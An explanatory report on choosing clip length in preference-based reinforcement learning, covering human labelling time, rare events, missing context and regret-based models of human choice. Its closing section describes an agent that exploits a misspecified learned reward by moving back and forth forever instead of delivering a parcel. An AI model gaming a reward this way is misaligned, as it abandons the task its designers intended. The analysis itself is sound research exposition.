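# How long should demonstrations be when people compare agent behaviour?

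## What is a person asked to compare, and where does length come in?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from a person's comparisons of its behaviour instead of a programmed reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. It adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward over time. Somebody has to write the function that produces the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A simple function of the robot's sensors captures that goal only roughly, and an agent can score well without doing what its designers meant. But a person who cannot write the function or steer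 the robot through the task can often watch two attempts and tell which is better.

Whoever designs the training chooses the length of what the person watches. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent observed and did in one run. A segment is a continuous stretch of a trajectory, L steps long, and a clip is a segment as a person sees it, usually a short video. Here, a demonstration is agent behaviour shown to a person for judgement. Much of robotics uses the word for a human showing the agent how to act, but this report does not use it that way below. A query is one request to say which of two demonstrations is better.

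### The training loop

The loop that Christiano and colleagues built runs like this:

1. The agent acts under its current policy and produces a set of trajectories.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments out of those trajectories and shows each pair to a person as two clips.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the system drops the pair.
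4. The system fits a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour so as to reproduce the answers collected so far.
5. The agent carries on with ordinary reinforcement learning and treats the model's scores as its reward. Its behaviour changes, and the next clips come from the changed behaviour.

The agent keeps acting while people judge its behaviour and the reward model is fitted to their judgments. People judge less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the reward model scores all of it. Other systems differ mainly at the fourth step. Some learn a utility, which is a single score for a whole trajectory, and others estimate directly which policy the person has in mind, without using scores.

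The person gives one answer about many steps, but the reward model has to assign a number to every step. Working out which steps led to the person's judgement is called credit assignment. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), lists it as a general challenge wherever people compare trajectories.

### From a choice to a score

To fit scores to choices, the system needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $R_A$ for the sum of the model's scores over the steps of segment A, and $R_B$ for the same sum over segment B. The probability that the person prefers A is then

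$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two sums matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of their game.

Suppose that each segment has three steps. The reward model gives the steps of A scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1.0, and the steps of B scores of 0.1, 0.0 and −0.1, which add up to 0. The difference is 1.0, so under the formula the person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the person does choose A, the loss is small, −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and the fitting procedure shifts the scores of all six steps to make that choice more probable, without any information about which step put the person off.

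Length affects the prediction because rewards are summed over each segment. If both segments run for six steps and A keeps the same average lead per step, the difference doubles to 2.0 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A rises to 88%. On this model, longer demonstrations should produce more decisive answers, as long as the better behaviour stays better throughout. This prediction rests on the assumption that people judge by the partial return, the sum of rewards inside the segment, which later work disputes.

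Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because the formula alone predicts that mistakes vanish as the gap between two clips widens, while real people still make some. This lowers the 73% in the example to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. They used the same 10% for every query, which implies that a one-second clip and a ten-minute film are equally easy to misjudge. This caused no problems in their experiments, where all clips were about equally short.

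### Whole trajectories

The shortest things a person can be asked to compare are two single actions in the same situation. Abdelkareem and colleagues class this as demanding when the answer has to reflect long-run success, because the expert must then predict how the rest of the run would turn out. With a full trajectory, the expert can see the result instead of having to predict it.

Early work on comparing agent behaviour used full trajectories. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarm robots, small machines that act together in large numbers. The desired behaviour is defined for the whole swarm, so nobody can say what reward a single robot should get, and swarms can't be simulated accurately. Instead, the robot runs a policy for a fixed number of steps, and an expert ranks the run against earlier ones in an archive. The robot learns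 a utility function from the rankings and uses it to search for a better policy to show next. In one test, a robot had to cross a maze in runs of 2,000 steps, where an ideal robot would need about 1,000. The expert was a program that preferred whichever run got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that consulted the expert directly and learned no utility function.

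The authors had a technical reason to want long runs, because they described each trajectory by the fraction of time the robot spent in each of several hundred sensorimotor states, and a few steps give a poor estimate of those fractions. Each state was a cluster of similar sensor and motor readings.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, kept this description but simplified the expert's job, which was now to compare each new trajectory only with the best one so far. The learner also chose what to show more carefully, picking the policy with the highest expected benefit, averaged over all the utilities that still fitted the expert's answers. They tested the method on two standard problems. In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley within 1,000 steps, and the simulated expert preferred the run that reached the top soonest or, failing that,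 came closest to it. In the cancer treatment problem, the agent sets a drug dose each month for 12 months, and the simulated expert preferred the patient with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end.

The comparison method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which an expert first performs the task and the program infers a reward that would explain the performance. That method found the best policy in its second round on the cancer problem and after about seven rounds on the mountain car. APRIL caught up after 15 rankings on both. Each ranking supplies one bit, whether a demonstration is better or worse than the best so far, so a couple of dozen bits were enough to replace an expert performance. A general-purpose optimiser that received the same kind of demonstrations never caught up in the rounds allowed.

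In both problems the expert's rule depends on how the run ends or on the best moment in it. Twenty steps from the middle of a mountain car run would give such an expert very little information, so the test problems favoured whole trajectories. The expert was also a program that could process 1,000 steps without effort and without losing track of them, so the results could not show either drawback of long demonstrations.

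### Short runs from a shared start

In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli took the opposite approach in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They asked an expert to compare two short runs, by two different policies from the same starting state, and say which was more like the behaviour wanted. The runs were 10 steps long in most of their four test problems (the paper gives both 10 and 20 for balancing a pole on a cart) and 300 steps in a bicycle-balancing problem whose full episode lasts 30,000. The bicycle simulator uses a very fine time scale, so 300 steps come to a few seconds of riding, and a full episode would take several minutes to watch.

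Their reasons were mostly about the person making the comparison. They wrote that keeping runs much shorter than the full episode matters for "expert usability", and that a pair of short runs is intuitive and manageable to assess. They criticised earlier work by Akrour's group because its trajectories had to be long enough to estimate how often the agent visits each state, and because the expert had to know how well a demonstrated policy could be expected to perform. In their own method, the expert would judge "trajectory snippets not whole solutions".

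Because both runs start from the same state, neither can look better merely for having begun in a better place. But the method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and knowledge of which states are worth starting from. From most positions, for example, the bicycle falls whatever the rider does, so a good policy and a bad one look much alike. The authors had to restrict the starts to nearly balanced positions, where poor policies stood out. In the mountain car problem, the difficulty was choosing which policies to compare. Random pairs were often hard to tell apart, and it took more than 500 of them to match 50 queries that the learner selected for their effect on its beliefs.

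No people took part in these experiments either. A program gave the answers by measuring how far each run strayed from what a hand-designed target policy would have done, and its answers included some random error. The experiments therefore could not test the argument for short runs, which is plausible but depends on what people find manageable.

### Who first stated the trade-off?

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag first used real experts in 2013, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, where they tested the method on a small wheeled robot that had to drive up to another robot with its lights on. The robot ran each policy for 80 steps, and the expert then touched its front sensors for "better than the best so far" or its back sensors for "worse". The experts were the authors themselves, and they still made mistakes. In one of five runs, the expert favoured a trajectory that spent clearly less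 time at the goal, which misled the learner for a round before it recovered. APRIL had assumed error-free answers, and the authors concluded that this assumption hardly holds outside simulation.

*Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag), a companion workshop paper from the same group, appears to be the first to state both sides of the trade-off explicitly. It says that Wilson's short trajectories depend on a way of sampling starting states that lead to interesting behaviour. APRIL needs no such selection, but its expert has to watch whole trajectories, which may make errors of judgement more likely. A year later, *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) stated the trade-off more firmly. Short demonstrations limit the burden on the expert, provided that somebody knows where to start them and that the expert can compare fragments of behaviour at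 all. Long ones raise "the chances of ranking noise", that is, of answers that differ from the ranking the expert would give with full attention and full information.

None of these papers varied the length and counted the errors, so the claim about noise was a reasoned guess. The simulated experiments of 2014 point to another cause of error, unrelated to length. Errors were most common early in training, when all the demonstrations were poor and so hard to rank.

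By then the group had moved some way towards short demonstrations. In 2011 Akrour and colleagues noted that an expert may like or dislike a fragment of a trajectory more than the whole. By 2013 they expected preferences to be more informative when the piece of behaviour was better framed, and they named the choice of starting state as the obstacle. Meanwhile they had found a different way to save the expert effort. The expert compares each new trajectory with the best so far, which they have already seen, so they watch only one demonstration per query and judge it against a memory. Akrour and colleagues reckoned that this halves the burden. It presumably works less well when the remembered run is longer, though they did not examine that.

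The two groups used some of the same test problems, so their figures can be compared. The last column is the length of a demonstration multiplied by the number of new demonstrations needed, which is one per answer for Akrour's group and two per answer for Wilson's.

| Problem | Work | Steps per demonstration | Answers | Steps to watch in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | up to 1,000 | about 15 | up to 15,000 |
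| Mountain car | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | 10 | about 50 | about 1,000 |
| Pole on a cart | Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | 3,000 | about 2 | about 6,000 |
| Pole on a cart | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | 10 or 20 | about 15 | 300 to 600 |
| Bicycle | Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | up to 30,000 | about 15 | up to 450,000 |
| Bicycle | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | 300 | about 20 | about 12,000 |

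The long demonstrations required fewer answers but far more watching. The figures are rough, and the rows differ in more than length. The learners worked differently, the standards of success were not identical, and the 50 for the mountain car is only the point at which Wilson's group compared its methods. Akrour and colleagues credit their small gain on the bicycle to a learner with fewer parameters to estimate, and do not mention length. They also report that their bicycle controllers tended either to fall within 300 steps or to stay up until the end. If Wilson's policies behaved likewise, a viewer could have predicted nearly all of a ride from its first 1%. In the cancer problem, by contrast, the expert's criterion depends only on the final month.

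### Clips for people who are not experts

Christiano and colleagues adopted Wilson's short comparisons but made two changes. First, working with simulated robots and Atari video games, they did not assume that the agent can restart from any chosen state, so the two clips in a query generally begin in different situations. One clip may then look better only because the agent was luckier beforehand, which they concede makes answers harder to interpret. Second, they used real people. Contractors without special knowledge read one or two sentences about the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, each clip one to two seconds long.

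*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* estimates that its experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as those of Akrour's group, which used whole trajectories, but less than ten times the human time. The estimate is loose because the expert in most of the earlier experiments was a program. Still, short clips made it practical to ask for thousands of answers. The reward model needed that many because it was now a deep neural network with no hand-made features.

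Later methods largely kept the segment as the unit of comparison. One that Abdelkareem and colleagues review crops segments at random after a person has judged them, on the assumption that the judgment still holds for the cropped segments.

Length affects three things. The first is human time. The person has to watch two demonstrations, understand them and answer, and at least the watching takes longer as L grows. The second is information, meaning how much an answer narrows down what the person wants. A longer demonstration may include the outcome that decides the comparison, but a choice between two options gives at most one bit at any length, and the learner has to spread that bit over more steps when the demonstration is longer. The third is ranking noise, which can come from clips that are too short to show the difference or too long to follow carefully.

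## How much human time does a longer clip cost?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose the length of their clips partly based on how long raters took to answer. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds and the Atari clips 1.7 seconds. A robot clip contained between 15 and 60 steps depending on the task, so two clips that take the same time to watch can differ fourfold in the number of steps the reward model has to score. Human time depends on a clip's duration, so in this section L is the length of a clip in seconds.

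The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. The simulated robots needed 700 answers and the Atari games 5,500. The experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. These figures roughly agree. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes, but 5,500 answers fit into five hours only if the average is close to 3 seconds. The authors estimated that 5,000 answers take about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each. When they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, they gave 900 answers themselves in less than an hour.

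The set-up encouraged quick answers. Raters could respond with the arrow keys, and the instructions told them to judge only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Raters for the Atari games also had to play the game for five minutes first, but they spent this time only once, whatever the clip length.

Five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for one Atari experiment cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion depends on each answer taking a few seconds.

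### Single frames and longer clips

Christiano and colleagues tested single frames, which take no time to play, on the simulated robots. They cut the segments to one step and gave the learner 700 answers. Averaged over five runs, the results were much worse than with longer clips. They judged that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the clips, but did not estimate how many. They left the Atari games out of this test because the reward model there takes several consecutive frames as input.

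A program gave the answers in that test by comparing the true rewards, so the test measured how much the learner learns from a frame but not how long a person needs to judge one.

The evidence on human time comes from what the authors noticed while working with raters. Comparing two short clips was nearly as fast as comparing two single states, because people needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer clips, the time grew roughly in proportion to length. The authors also found longer clips significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. They therefore tried to choose the shortest clip length at which judging time had become linear. They published no timings, so readers cannot check where the linear part begins, or whether it begins at the same length for a walking robot and a game of Pong.

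*LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several teachers who want different things, also found that longer clips gave better results for the same number of queries. It gave each teacher 300 queries and tried clips of 50, 35 and 1 steps, and the method held up reasonably well with the shorter ones. Fixing the number of queries favours long clips, however, because it ignores the extra time a person would need to watch them.

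### Two models of labelling time

Two simple formulas capture what the raters' behaviour might mean for longer clips. Let a be a fixed time per query, in seconds, and b the number of seconds a person spends for each second of clip length. If the two clips play side by side and the person watches them once, b is 1. If they play one after the other, b is 2. The first model has a floor and the second is a sum:

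$$T_{\text{floor}}(L) = \max(a,\, bL) \qquad\qquad T_{\text{sum}}(L) = a + bL$$

The floor model assumes that people work out what is going on while the clips play. They need a seconds to do this, even if the clips are shorter than a/b. Beyond that length, watching takes longer than understanding, and the time grows in proportion to L. The graph of time against L therefore has a kink at a/b, which is the length that the rule of Christiano and colleagues selects.

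Their two findings about usefulness explain why the kink is a sensible choice under this model. If V(L) is the value to the learner of one answer, the value gained per second of human time is V(L) divided by the time per query.

- Below the kink, the time is always a. Longer clips are more helpful per clip, so V(L)/a rises with L, and the extra length is free.
- Above the kink, the time is bL. Longer clips are less helpful per frame, so V(L)/(bL) falls as L grows.

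The value per second is therefore highest at L = a/b. If a is 3 seconds and the person watches one clip after the other, so that b = 2, this maximum is at 1.5 seconds, which is also the length of the robot clips. The paper does not give values for a or b, so this is only a consistency check.

The sum model adds the time needed to understand the situation and press a key to the viewing time. Total time then increases linearly with clip length from the start, so there is no kink, and the most efficient length depends on how quickly V(L) grows. Real labelling probably falls between the two models, since people can think while they watch but cannot answer before they have seen enough.

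With a = 3 seconds and b = 1, the sum model gives these figures:

| Clip length | Time per query | Queries per hour | Viewing time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 720 | 24 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 23 seconds | about 157 | 52 minutes |
| 200 seconds | 203 seconds | about 18 | 59 minutes |

With two-second clips, the person spends more than half of each hour on things other than viewing. Making the clips ten times longer cuts the number of answers per hour by a factor of only 4.6, because giving fewer answers also means spending less time on those other things. The next tenfold increase cuts the number nearly ninefold, because viewing already takes up most of the hour. A 20-second clip is worth the extra time if an answer about it teaches the learner at least 4.6 times as much as an answer about a two-second clip. The 5,000 answers that cost Christiano and colleagues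 about $36 would take 32 hours with 20-second clips and cost about $230 at the same wage, unless the learner could manage with fewer.

If we leave out the fixed time per query, we underestimate the human time that short clips take. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) argue in *SP3O* that many short segments give more information than a few long ones of the same total length. Under the sum model, though, a thousand seconds of viewing takes 42 minutes of human time as 500 two-second queries, but only 19 minutes as 50 twenty-second queries. Short segments may still be better, but they have to give enough extra information to justify the extra 23 minutes.

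*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the 2017 work, provides a partial check on these numbers. It also used clips of about 1.7 seconds, and it counted human effort at 750 answers an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. The sum model with a = 3 and b = 1 predicts 4.7 seconds. But data from one clip length can't determine both a and b. Values of a = 1.4 and b = 2 fit just as well, and they imply 9 queries an hour for 200-second clips instead of 18. Both models also leave out errors from fatigue and assume that people watch the last minute as easily as the first.

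### A few hundred bits an hour

Ibarz and colleagues called comparisons an inefficient way of getting information from people, at "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". Their labelling rate supports this. If each answer carries at most one bit, 750 answers an hour give at most 750 bits. They observed that their raters made mistakes in 5 to 10% of cases, which lowers the maximum to about 0.5 to 0.7 bits per answer, or 400 to 535 bits an hour. Under the sum model, 20-second clips would yield at most 157 bits an hour even if nobody made a mistake.

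Their largest experiments used 6,800 answers, or about nine hours of labelling at that rate. They found that recordings of an expert playing the game typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. The recordings were fairly quick to make, ranging from about 12 minutes of play for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q*bert at 15 steps a second. The benefit varied, and in the racing game Enduro the recordings made performance worse because the expert played worse than the trained agents.

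### Whole trajectories and a real robot

Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected roughly a hundred times as many answers as Akrour's group, for less than ten times the human time. This also implies that judging a whole trajectory took more than ten times as long as judging two clips. People took 3 to 5 seconds to judge two clips, so a whole trajectory would have taken more than 30 to 50 seconds.

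Whole trajectories were not necessarily the better use of human time, because the tasks were very different. The earlier work used small problems or continuous ones with about four degrees of freedom, while the later simulated robots had dozens. Nobody ran both lengths on the same task with the same learner, so the comparison shows how much human time a query takes at each length, but not which length trains an agent sooner.

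Running a physical robot adds human time that a video clip does not require. In the 2013 experiment by Akrour and colleagues, the expert had to wait through each 80-step run and then return the robot to its starting position by hand. The paper does not give the length of a run in seconds, but the robot's camera took four images a second, so a run lasted about 20 seconds if the robot made one step per image. In the sum model, the time spent resetting the robot is part of a, and a shorter run does not reduce it.

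Showing a short piece of behaviour is also harder on a physical robot. To demonstrate something from the middle of a task, the robot first has to reach that point, or somebody has to place it there. Akrour and colleagues noted that a robot can hardly reproduce a trajectory, even from a fixed starting point, because of noise in the environment. The learner therefore cannot pick the most useful trajectory from a pool and show it to the expert unless somebody has recorded every trajectory beforehand. Recording makes short clips possible, but the robot still needs time to act.

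The docking task was easy enough that the time spent on demonstrations didn't matter much. It needed about six answers, which at 20 seconds a run meant two minutes of waiting plus the resets. A longer test used a simulated grid with runs of 300 steps, which the paper described as much less time-consuming. A program gave up to 60 answers in each of 41 trials, and only about three quarters of the trials reached the target behaviour. An expert doing the same experiment with a real robot would have had to watch almost 2,500 demonstrations.

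### Labelling times since 2025

Nothing published since 2025 contradicts the old figure of 3 to 5 seconds of human time for very short clips of simulated robots, but there has been little new measurement. The clips themselves have hardly changed. Human raters watched segments of 1.5 seconds for *CLARIFY* (2025) and about one or two seconds for *STAIR* (2025). In both cases the raters were the authors, who knew the tasks and gave between 20 and 100 answers at a time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors.

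*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closest to repeating the 2017 timings. The researchers sorted clips into two groups and judged one group against the other, so that a single decision produced several preferences between pairs of clips. They taught three simulated robots new behaviours, including a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. Including the time spent looking for clips to compare, the backflip took 2 seconds per preference and the other two behaviours took 3.5 and 3.9. These figures are similar to the 2017 ones, but a person comparing one pair at a time would presumably need longer per preference.

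Ordinary users can be much slower. In the user study for *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people choosing behaviours for a robot took 27 seconds per query on average, at least five times the 2017 figure. The participants answered only about 15 queries each, so they had little time to get faster, whereas Christiano's contractors answered hundreds or thousands.

The best recent evidence on how human time grows with clip length comes from a different task, finding faults in computer-generated videos of robots. *RoboGaze* (2026) describes a system for doing this, and its developers had people annotate 914 clips of 5 to 149 seconds. Annotators watched each clip once for the gist and again for possible faults, then went through each fault at reduced speed to mark its start and end. One pass took about 24 times as long as the clip, and a one-minute clip took five to six times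 as long as a ten-second one.

Those two figures allow a rough fit of the sum model. If the time had no fixed part, the one-minute clip would take six times as long. If the ratio is five, the fixed part equals the time needed for 2.5 seconds of clip, or about one minute of work. The time was therefore nearly proportional to length, as Christiano and colleagues had observed for their longer clips. But b was above 20, because the annotators had to locate and describe every fault. A person who only has to pick the better of two clips can skip most of that work, but would have to do some of it if also asked for reasons or for the moment of a mistake. The 14% of clips that ran beyond 40 seconds took up nearly half of the labelling time.

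Written material differs because readers set their own pace. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each read 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six dimensions. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, but individual medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. The fastest annotator, a professional reader, must have read at least 500 words a minute. With text, b varies several-fold between people, so a budget based on one fast reader will be too small.

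Comparisons that depend on long videos differ most from the older figures. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), annotators chose between two written answers to a question about a video. They were shown the relevant video evidence, and the differences between the answers were underlined, but their median times were still 7 to 11 minutes, or five to nine choices an hour. Three people judged each pair, so one settled comparison took roughly 20 to 30 minutes of human time. At the average pay of $8.23 an hour, each choice cost about $1 to $1.50, compared with less than a cent per answer in the 2017 estimate of $36 for 5,000 answers.

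## What does a short clip leave out?

A short clip is quick to judge because it leaves out most of the run. If a bicycle controller that stays upright for 300 steps will stay upright for 30,000, the first few seconds are enough to judge it. In other tasks, the missing part would change the viewer's judgment because it contains a rare event, context needed to understand the clip, or the results of the agent's actions.

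### Rare events

Suppose a robot works well for ten minutes except for one mistake, such as dropping a cup, which lasts one second. A two-second clip cut at random from the run can start at any moment in the first 598 seconds. It will show some of the mistake only if it starts between two seconds before the mistake begins and the moment the mistake ends. That window is three seconds long, so the probability is 3/598, or about 0.5%. To show the whole mistake, the clip has to start in the one second before the mistake begins, which has a probability of 1/598, or about 0.17%.

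For a run of T seconds, a mistake of d seconds and a clip of L seconds, the two probabilities are

$$p_{\text{any}} = \frac{L + d}{T - L} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{all}} = \frac{L - d}{T - L}$$

as long as the clip is longer than the mistake and the mistake is not close to either end of the run. The chance that n random clips all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of catching it therefore takes $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ clips, or about 3/p when p is small. For the dropped cup, this gives:

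| Clip length | Clips for a 95% chance of seeing any of it | Viewing time | Clips for a 95% chance of seeing all of it | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | about 600 | 20 minutes | about 1,800 | 60 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 82 | 27 minutes | 90 | 30 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 25 | 25 minutes | 26 | 26 minutes |
| Whole run | 1 | 10 minutes | 1 | 10 minutes |

Random clips of any length do worse than the whole run because they overlap, so the person watches some parts of the run several times and others never. The fixed time per query widens the gap. If the system pairs each of the 600 clips with a clip from another run and the person watches one after the other, the sum model with a = 3 seconds and b = 2 gives 70 minutes of human time, compared with 20 minutes for comparing two whole runs.

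Cutting the run into 300 consecutive clips would also show everything in ten minutes, but there is a 50% chance that a cut would split the mistake between two clips. A system that can estimate roughly where the mistake is could pick better clips than either method.

Raters may not be able to judge a mistake when a clip shows only part of it, so Christiano and colleagues gave their raters a rule for deaths in the Atari games. Raters were to treat a clip as definitely bad if it might contain even one frame of the agent dying. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat its performance as average, so a death just before the clip had no effect on the answer.

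Whole runs lose their advantage over clips when a mistake is rare across runs as well as within them. Training normally draws clips from many runs, and the 5,500 queries for an Atari game contain 11,000 clips. If every ten-minute run included one dropped cup, about 55 of those clips would show part of the fall. If only one run in a hundred did, the expected number would be 0.55, and there would be a 58% chance that no rater ever saw a cup fall. Showing whole runs would not solve this problem, because a 95% chance of catching the mistake would take 299 runs, or 50 hours of viewing. For the same chance, random two-second clips would take 33 hours to show part of the fall and 100 hours to show all of it. Watching a run from beginning to end helps a person judge that run fairly, but it is no faster at finding the runs that contain mistakes.

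### Context

In the Atari game Qbert, the player has to change the colour of as many blocks as possible without jumping off the side or running into enemies. Qbert was the clearest failure in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. After 5,500 answers from real people, the agent still could not get past the first level. The researchers suggested that short clips of Qbert "can be confusing and difficult to evaluate".

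Simulated answers worked much better. When a program compared the true rewards in clips that were also 1.7 seconds long, the agent eventually played nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, though it learned more slowly. The clips must therefore have contained enough information to learn the game. But the program had access to the points, while a person had to work out from the video which jumps had achieved anything. That presumably depends on a block's colour before the jump and the colour it should become, which a viewer who joins in the middle may not know.

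This explanation is only a suspicion. The result with real people comes from a single run, whereas the simulated results are averages of three. Answers from real people also did slightly worse than simulated ones in most of the other games. Christiano and colleagues list several possible reasons, including mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and answers that arrived at an uneven rate. They did not repeat the Qbert experiment with longer clips, which would have tested the explanation directly.

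"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that Atari clips were often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context. Raters also played each game for five minutes first, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. When the missing context is general knowledge of the task, teaching it once takes less time than lengthening every clip. Practice doesn't help when the rater needs to know what happened a few seconds earlier in that run.

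### What happens after the clip

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two segments in which a car moves at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but has not hit anything yet, so its rewards add up to zero. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape and loses some reward. Anyone who judged only by the rewards within the segments would have to choose the car that is about to crash.

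Most reward models rest on the assumption that people do judge in this way. For a segment σ of L steps, with reward $r_t$ at step t, the partial return is

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t$$

and the usual form of the Bradley-Terry model compares the partial returns of the two segments. Knox and colleagues proposed to compare their regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same states. This requires one more quantity, the value V*(s) of a state s. It is the total reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible. When chance plays no part in the task,

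$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left( \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t + V^*(s_L) \right)$$

where $s_0$ is the first state of the segment and $s_L$ the last. The first term is the best total available at the start. The bracket adds what the agent collected during the segment to the best total still available at the end. Perfect play makes the two equal, so the regret is zero, and every poor move increases it. The formula for the person's choice keeps its shape, with the order reversed because less regret is better:

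$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which an agent loses one point for every move until it reaches a goal. They show two segments, each with a partial return of −2, but one contains only optimal moves and the other only bad ones. Suppose both segments start five moves from the goal, so the best possible return from there (V*) is −5.

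- After two moves towards the goal, the agent is three moves away and V* is −3. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0.
- After two moves away from the goal, the agent is seven moves away and V* is −7. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

If people judge by partial return, they will choose each segment half the time. If they judge by regret, they will choose the good moves with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%.

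When outcomes depend partly on luck, regret is instead the sum over all steps of V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. This formula counts bad decisions but not bad luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket adds to regret even if the ticket wins, although the win gives a high partial return.

### Which of the two do people go by?

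To find out, Knox and colleagues needed a task whose true rewards they knew and could teach, so they used a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either event ended the run. Each move cost one dollar on ordinary road and two on brick. Some squares held a coin worth one dollar, and others had a roadblock that cost one. Participants recruited online read the rules, practised on small maps and drove the van twice on the map used in the study. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments.

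The researchers started with 143 people and removed 58 who did badly in a quiz on the rules and another 35 who had at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs. The researchers then scored each model's predictions of these answers with the loss −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual answer. The last column of the table shows the average loss converted back into a typical probability.

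| Model of the person's choice | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret did better, but neither model predicted the answers well. One reason is that the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so these probabilities don't show how well either would do on ordinary pairs. The fitted weights are more informative about how people chose. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the value of the final state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state −0.53. Regret would require 1 and −1, and pure partial return would require zero for both. So people cared almost as much about where a segment left the van as about the money it made on the way, but they adjusted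 for where it had started only about half as much as regret would require.

Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Assuming a constant chance that people answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the predictions.

These participants knew the map and the value of everything on it, so they were well placed to think ahead. A contractor watching an unfamiliar robot may be less able to predict what comes next. Yet raters also seem to have thought ahead in Enduro, where the agent earns points by passing other cars. They tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, even though Christiano and colleagues had told them to judge only the clip itself.

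### How the reward model goes wrong

When people judge a clip by what they expect to happen after it, but the reward model is fitted as if they judged only the steps shown, the fitting procedure attributes their preferences to those steps. If they prefer a van that moves towards its goal, the procedure raises the reward for those moves and lowers it for moves in the other direction. This can be useful in a game like Enduro, where an agent rarely passes a car by acting at random, because a reward for getting closer gives it something to learn from. In Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm.

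Comparisons of equally long segments leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises both segments' sums equally, so the constant cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. In a task that ends at a goal, however, the constant can reverse what the agent should do. If each move earns −1, the agent should reach the goal quickly, but adding 2 to every step makes each move earn +1, and the agent should then avoid the goal forever.

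In the example with the two vans, a move towards the goal has a regret of 0 and a move away has a regret of 2. If people answer based on regret but the reward model assumes they answer based on partial return, it will learn a reward of c for a move towards the goal and c − 2 for a move away, where c is a constant that the answers do not determine. One step back and one step forward then earn a total of 2c − 2. If the fitted c is above 1, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that delivers the parcel.

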